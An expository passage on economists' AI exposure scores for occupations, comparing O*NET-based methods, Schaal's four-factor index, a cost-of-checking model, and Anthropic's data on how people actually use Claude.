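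Anthropic fixed the goal, the kind of business and the premises, and let Claude choose the products, prices and suppliers. Sales and cost data came in daily, mistakes cost little, and people could step in, so the shop met most of the conditions for delegation in *Can AI Do Strategy?* It was a weak test of strategy, because nobody asked Claude whether to open a shop, and many of its customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick it. New models, new tools and stricter procedures together improved the results between the phases, but the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

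## Scoring every occupation by these criteria

Economists have used the argument about what machines can do to create exposure scores, which rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do or speed up. A high score doesn't mean that people will lose their jobs, because a worker who finishes in half the time may take on more work.

### From a list of tasks to a score

Nearly all the scores start from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes about 900 occupations and lists almost 19,000 tasks. An event planner's tasks include choosing suppliers, coordinating services such as catering and transport, and inspecting venues. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Their approach would work roughly like this for an event planner:

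1. A rater judges whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. The task gets 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.
2. The researchers give each task a weight, such as its share of working time.
3. They calculate the weighted average, which is the occupation's score.

Suppose, with invented figures, that choosing suppliers gets a 1 and takes 30% of the time, coordinating services gets 0.5 and takes 50%, and inspecting venues gets 0 and takes 20%. The score is

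(0.3 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.55

The half credit for tasks that need extra software changes scores considerably. The planner's score would be 0.30 with no credit and 0.80 with full credit. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rated every task again with seven newer models and adjusted the results to fit actual use of Claude. With half credit, they counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 study, and with no credit they counted more. They write that the right amount of credit is a choice that "no data can settle".

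### Three sets of predictions

In 2013 Frey and Osborne scored whole jobs instead of tasks. They labelled 70 jobs by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict the label from nine O\*NET ratings of things that were hard for machines, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They applied the model to 702 occupations. In 2018 Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and the economist Daniel Rock had online workers rate 2,069 work activities on 23 points developed from the criteria that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had published a year earlier.

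Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared these scores with several others. For the 2023 study, they used a second set of scores, which rates how much of a task a language model could do by itself. This set agrees closely with the first set.

| Scores | Two of the most exposed jobs | Relation to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter | Lower-paid jobs are more exposed |
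| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018 | Mechanical drafter, mortician | None |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Telephone operator, telemarketer | Higher-paid jobs are more exposed |

Telemarketers rank near the top of both the first list and the last, but the two sets of scores are otherwise almost unrelated. Some jobs that seemed safe from automation in 2013 are among the most exposed to language models.

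Of Frey and Osborne's three kinds of obstacle to automation, the need for originality no longer protects jobs much, since language models write and design. The need for dexterity still does, as the tests of robots on towels and light bulbs showed. The evidence on social skills is mixed. Steele and Cruz found that in 2025 people often used Claude for teaching and advising, but rarely used Claude or ChatGPT for negotiating with, caring for or directing others.

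Another weakness of the 2018 scores is their narrow range. On a scale from 1 to 5, every occupation scored between 2.83 and 3.91, and most were very close to 3.46. Averaging 23 ratings for each activity, and then averaging those results across a whole job, hides any single obstacle that might prevent automation. This may be why morticians, who do a good deal of physical work, scored near the top.

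### Schaal's four factors

All three studies started from what the technology of their time could do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that forecasting requires understanding how difficult a task fundamentally is, including how much training data exists and how many resources it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied similar ideas to the whole American labour market. His index bears more directly on the popular argument than the earlier scores because it rates data and tacit knowledge separately.

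Three AI models, OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each of about 19,000 tasks a score of 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 as the most automatable:

- performance variance (PV), or how widely results differ between workers with the same training, where a wide gap scores 2;
- data abundance (DA), or how many digital examples of the task exist;
- tacit knowledge (TK), where a task that needs little of it scores 2;
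- the algorithmic gap (AG), where a task scores 2 if it needs little of what human brains do efficiently, such as handling objects, reading emotions and learning from a few examples.

Schaal averaged the three models' answers and calculated each occupation's score as

E = Σ w × ¼(PV + DA + TK + AG) / Σ w

where the weight w is 2 for a core task of the occupation and 1 for any other. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers scored among the highest. Riggers, power-line repairers and quarry workers who split rock scored among the lowest. Of ten broad groups, management, STEM and the sciences were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. This looks like the reverse of the view that strategic work is safest.

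The formula averages the four factors, so a high rating on one can offset a low rating on another. A task with no recorded examples still gets 1.5 out of 2 if it has full marks on the other three. But under the popular argument, machines can take over a task *only* if it is both formalisable and data-rich, so a score based on it would use the lowest factor instead of the average. Schaal also didn't rate whether anyone can define success or check an attempt quickly. The ranking therefore doesn't test the popular argument, though it does show that scarce data and tacit knowledge need not put management at the bottom.

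### Why managers score high

Schaal's instructions to the AI raters illustrate the fourth factor with two tasks. Directing the activities of a business or department gets a 1, and repairing plumbing gets a 0. The other scores in this table are invented to show how a manager can get a higher overall score.

| Task | PV | DA | TK | AG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing a business or department | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
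| Repairing plumbing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The manager scores one point less than the plumber for tacit knowledge but one point more on each of the other three factors. Schaal took the idea behind the first of these, performance variance, from Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, which develops Moravec's evolutionary explanation of why perception is harder for machines than reasoning:

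1. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Evolution therefore cannot have set each connection. It could only shape the brain's general design and its way of learning.
2. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computing as a brain does, and far more data than a person encounters. Where people are still better, their brains must have better methods.
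3. Evolution had time to perfect such methods only for skills that are very old and mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving.
4. People differ little in heavily optimised skills, so those skills look easy. A wide gap between average and excellent performers, given equal training, suggests that evolution did little to optimise the skill, and that machines can overtake people sooner.

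By this reasoning, running a large organisation is a new activity that most people do badly, so a machine has a low standard to beat. Erdil expected AI to automate mathematics, research and software relatively early, and it has since made rapid progress in all three. But mathematics and much of software are also easy to check, so Jason Wei's "law" about verification explains that progress equally well. Management is a better way to test the two explanations against each other, because performance varies widely but results take years to judge.

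An average of four numbers leaves out most of Erdil's reservations about automating management. He called the gap between people one signal among many, expected the shortage of data to be particularly severe for managers, and saw legal and social reasons to keep people in the role. He predicted that AI would make managers much more productive without taking their jobs.

Wide variation can also come from luck and access to good deals, which partly explain why profits vary in venture capital. Luck also matters in devising trading strategies, Schaal's example of a high-variance task. A machine has little to learn from results that vary mainly because of luck, yet such a task still scores 2. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* questions whether anyone has ever properly tested the paradox.

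Finally, besides setting strategy, managers prepare budgets, write reports and arrange schedules. Such tasks could raise the group's score even if the strategic ones scored low, so the high ranking is evidence about managers' work as a whole. Tests of strategic decisions have given mixed results.

### Tacit knowledge and pay

Schaal reports in the paper's summary that better-paid work needs more tacit knowledge. A later passage seems to conflict with this, because it describes tacit knowledge as the only factor that falls with wages, but it refers to the score. According to the instructions in the appendix, raters gave 0 to tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge and 2 to tasks that need little, so a lower score means a greater need for it. Schaal also cites this result as a sign that highly educated jobs will be automated early. That doesn't follow, because by this criterion tasks that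 need more tacit knowledge are harder to automate.

Tacit knowledge is linked with pay partly because of how it is defined here. Schaal's instructions tell the raters to look for long training, education and seniority, all of which employers pay for. Tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense includes many skills that almost every adult has, such as folding a shirt, which would probably count as needing little tacit knowledge under Schaal's instructions.

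### What AI raters know

Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, so each set accounts for about half of the variation in the other. He takes this as support for using AI raters, since the two studies gave the raters very different instructions. He also reports negative relationships with several older indices, including the 2013 and 2018 scores. The paper's regression table alone can't confirm these relationships, because it compares occupations that are alike on all the other indices. An index can have a negative coefficient even if it ranks jobs in much the same order as Schaal's does.

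Agreement between AI raters is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. The models learned from similar text, including many opinions about which jobs AI will take, so they may make the same mistakes. Schaal found that Gemini tended to rate any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, and that it failed to rate about 40% of the tasks. He acknowledges that the examples in his instructions, such as software debugging as a task with abundant data, may have influenced the scores. In the 2023 study, however, people and GPT-4 gave similar ratings, so the results don't come entirely from the models.

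Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, tested how stable such ratings are. When they changed only the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, over 20% of the ratings changed. When they also gave the models relevant news reports and research summaries, fewer than 1.6% changed. The ratings also moved modestly closer to actual AI use. Stable ratings can still be wrong, and news reports may contain the same conventional opinion.

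### The cost of checking

None of these scores asks whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make this the centre of their model, which gives each task two costs. The first is the cost of having a machine do it,

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

where K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private data. H, which they call the task's entropy, reflects how many things somebody would have to measure to find the right answer. It is low for copying an invoice and high for business strategy. The second is the cost of checking the result,

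c_H = w × t / S

where w is the reviewer's pay, t is the time until the outcome becomes clear, and S is the reviewer's experience. A firm will automate a task if c_A is less than the wage of the person who does it now. It can do so safely only if c_H is also less than the most that the firm would pay for checking.

If a reviewer who earns $40 an hour and has an experience value of 1 needs 15 minutes to check a translated web page, the check costs 40 × 0.25 / 1 = $10. It may take eight years, or about 70,000 hours, to learn whether a start-up has succeeded. If the reviewer earns $200 an hour and has an experience value of 100, that check costs 200 × 70,000 / 100 = $140,000. The figures here and in the table are invented.

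| Task | Machine's cost | Person's wage | Cost of checking | Budget for checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a web page | $1 | $60 | $10 | $30 | The firm can automate it safely |
| Choose a start-up to fund | $50 | $5,000 | $140,000 | $20,000 | Automation is cheap but unsafe |
| Fold a shirt | $5 | $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.10 | A person keeps the task |
| Settle a feud between two directors | $20,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 | A person keeps it, and the result is hard to judge |

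Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks like the second, because a firm can save a lot of money by automating them while mistakes may stay hidden for years. They expect the number of such tasks to grow, because more computing lowers the first cost but doesn't show any sooner whether a start-up will succeed. Using more experienced reviewers may not make checking less expensive. A reviewer who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour raises the cost of checking by 50%.

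Multiplying years of waiting by an hourly wage seems odd, since nobody works on the check all that time. Catalini and colleagues reply that somebody remains responsible for the decision throughout. But a firm waits just as long when a person picks the start-up. Slow feedback is a reason to limit the stakes for any decision-maker, and it is a reason to prefer people only if they have a better record or can take responsibility in a way that software can't. S also has no natural unit, so the model is more useful for comparing tasks than for calculating actual costs.

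Catalini and colleagues also warn that AI systems that check each other's work may share blind spots. This is a real danger when one language model checks another's report, but much less of one when the checking is done by a proof checker such as Lean.

Anthropic's experience shows how much time it can take to check AI's work. By August 2026, AI agents there were working about six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have therefore built tools to monitor the agents, which takes less time than reading everything but can miss more.

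### What people use AI for

The simplest test of an exposure score is whether people use AI for the tasks it rates highly. In a March 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic compared how people used Claude with the scores that Eloundou and colleagues had given tasks in 2023. Tasks rated 0.5 or 1 accounted for 97% of the use, though they made up only about 56% of all tasks. The raters were therefore good at picking out the kinds of work that people would bring to a language model.

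The ratings were much worse at predicting how much of that work people would hand over. According to the ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered just 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage. Authorising repeat prescriptions had the top rating, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Laws, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can keep people from using AI for tasks it could do.

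This coverage figure depends partly on the scores. Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic counts a task as covered only if the 2023 study rated it at least 0.5, so heavy use of Claude for a task rated 0 would not count. The 97% figure avoids this problem because it includes all the use Anthropic observed.

Other sources support the general pattern. Schaal cites a Microsoft study of conversations with its Copilot assistant, in which use correlated with the 2023 scores at more than 0.7. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that European workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use AI, although some workers in the least exposed occupations also used it.

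Claude use differs most from Schaal's ranking in management. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users for the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. People in computing jobs made up about 30% of respondents, and computing tasks accounted for a similar share of use. Managers evidently use Claude a great deal, but mostly for tasks other than management.

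This fits the view that slow checking holds automation back, but other explanations are possible. A manager who asks for a summary before making a decision may appear in the data as someone writing a document. People may also take such questions to other systems. Steele and Cruz found that making decisions was among the most common uses of ChatGPT at work in 2025, but ranked lower for Claude. And Schaal was rating what machines could eventually do, so low use in 2026 doesn't refute his index. Claude's records are also a poor test of the other end of his ranking, because construction work would need a robot as well.

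The Economic Index also gives evidence that people delegate tasks they can't specify exactly. Anthropic used a classifier to rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each session. Claude decided least in calculations and translations, where the request largely determines the answer, and most when users wanted apps, websites, games or presentations, which could turn out well in many different ways. Few people could specify a good website exactly, but anyone can open one and judge fairly quickly whether it meets their needs.

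The survey also asked people what they thought AI would never be able to do. Many named judgement, understanding context, and managing people. Those with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. Their estimate of the share of their tasks that AI could already do was about 10 percentage points lower than that of people in their first year of work, but they expected the share to rise by about as much over the next year as everyone else did.
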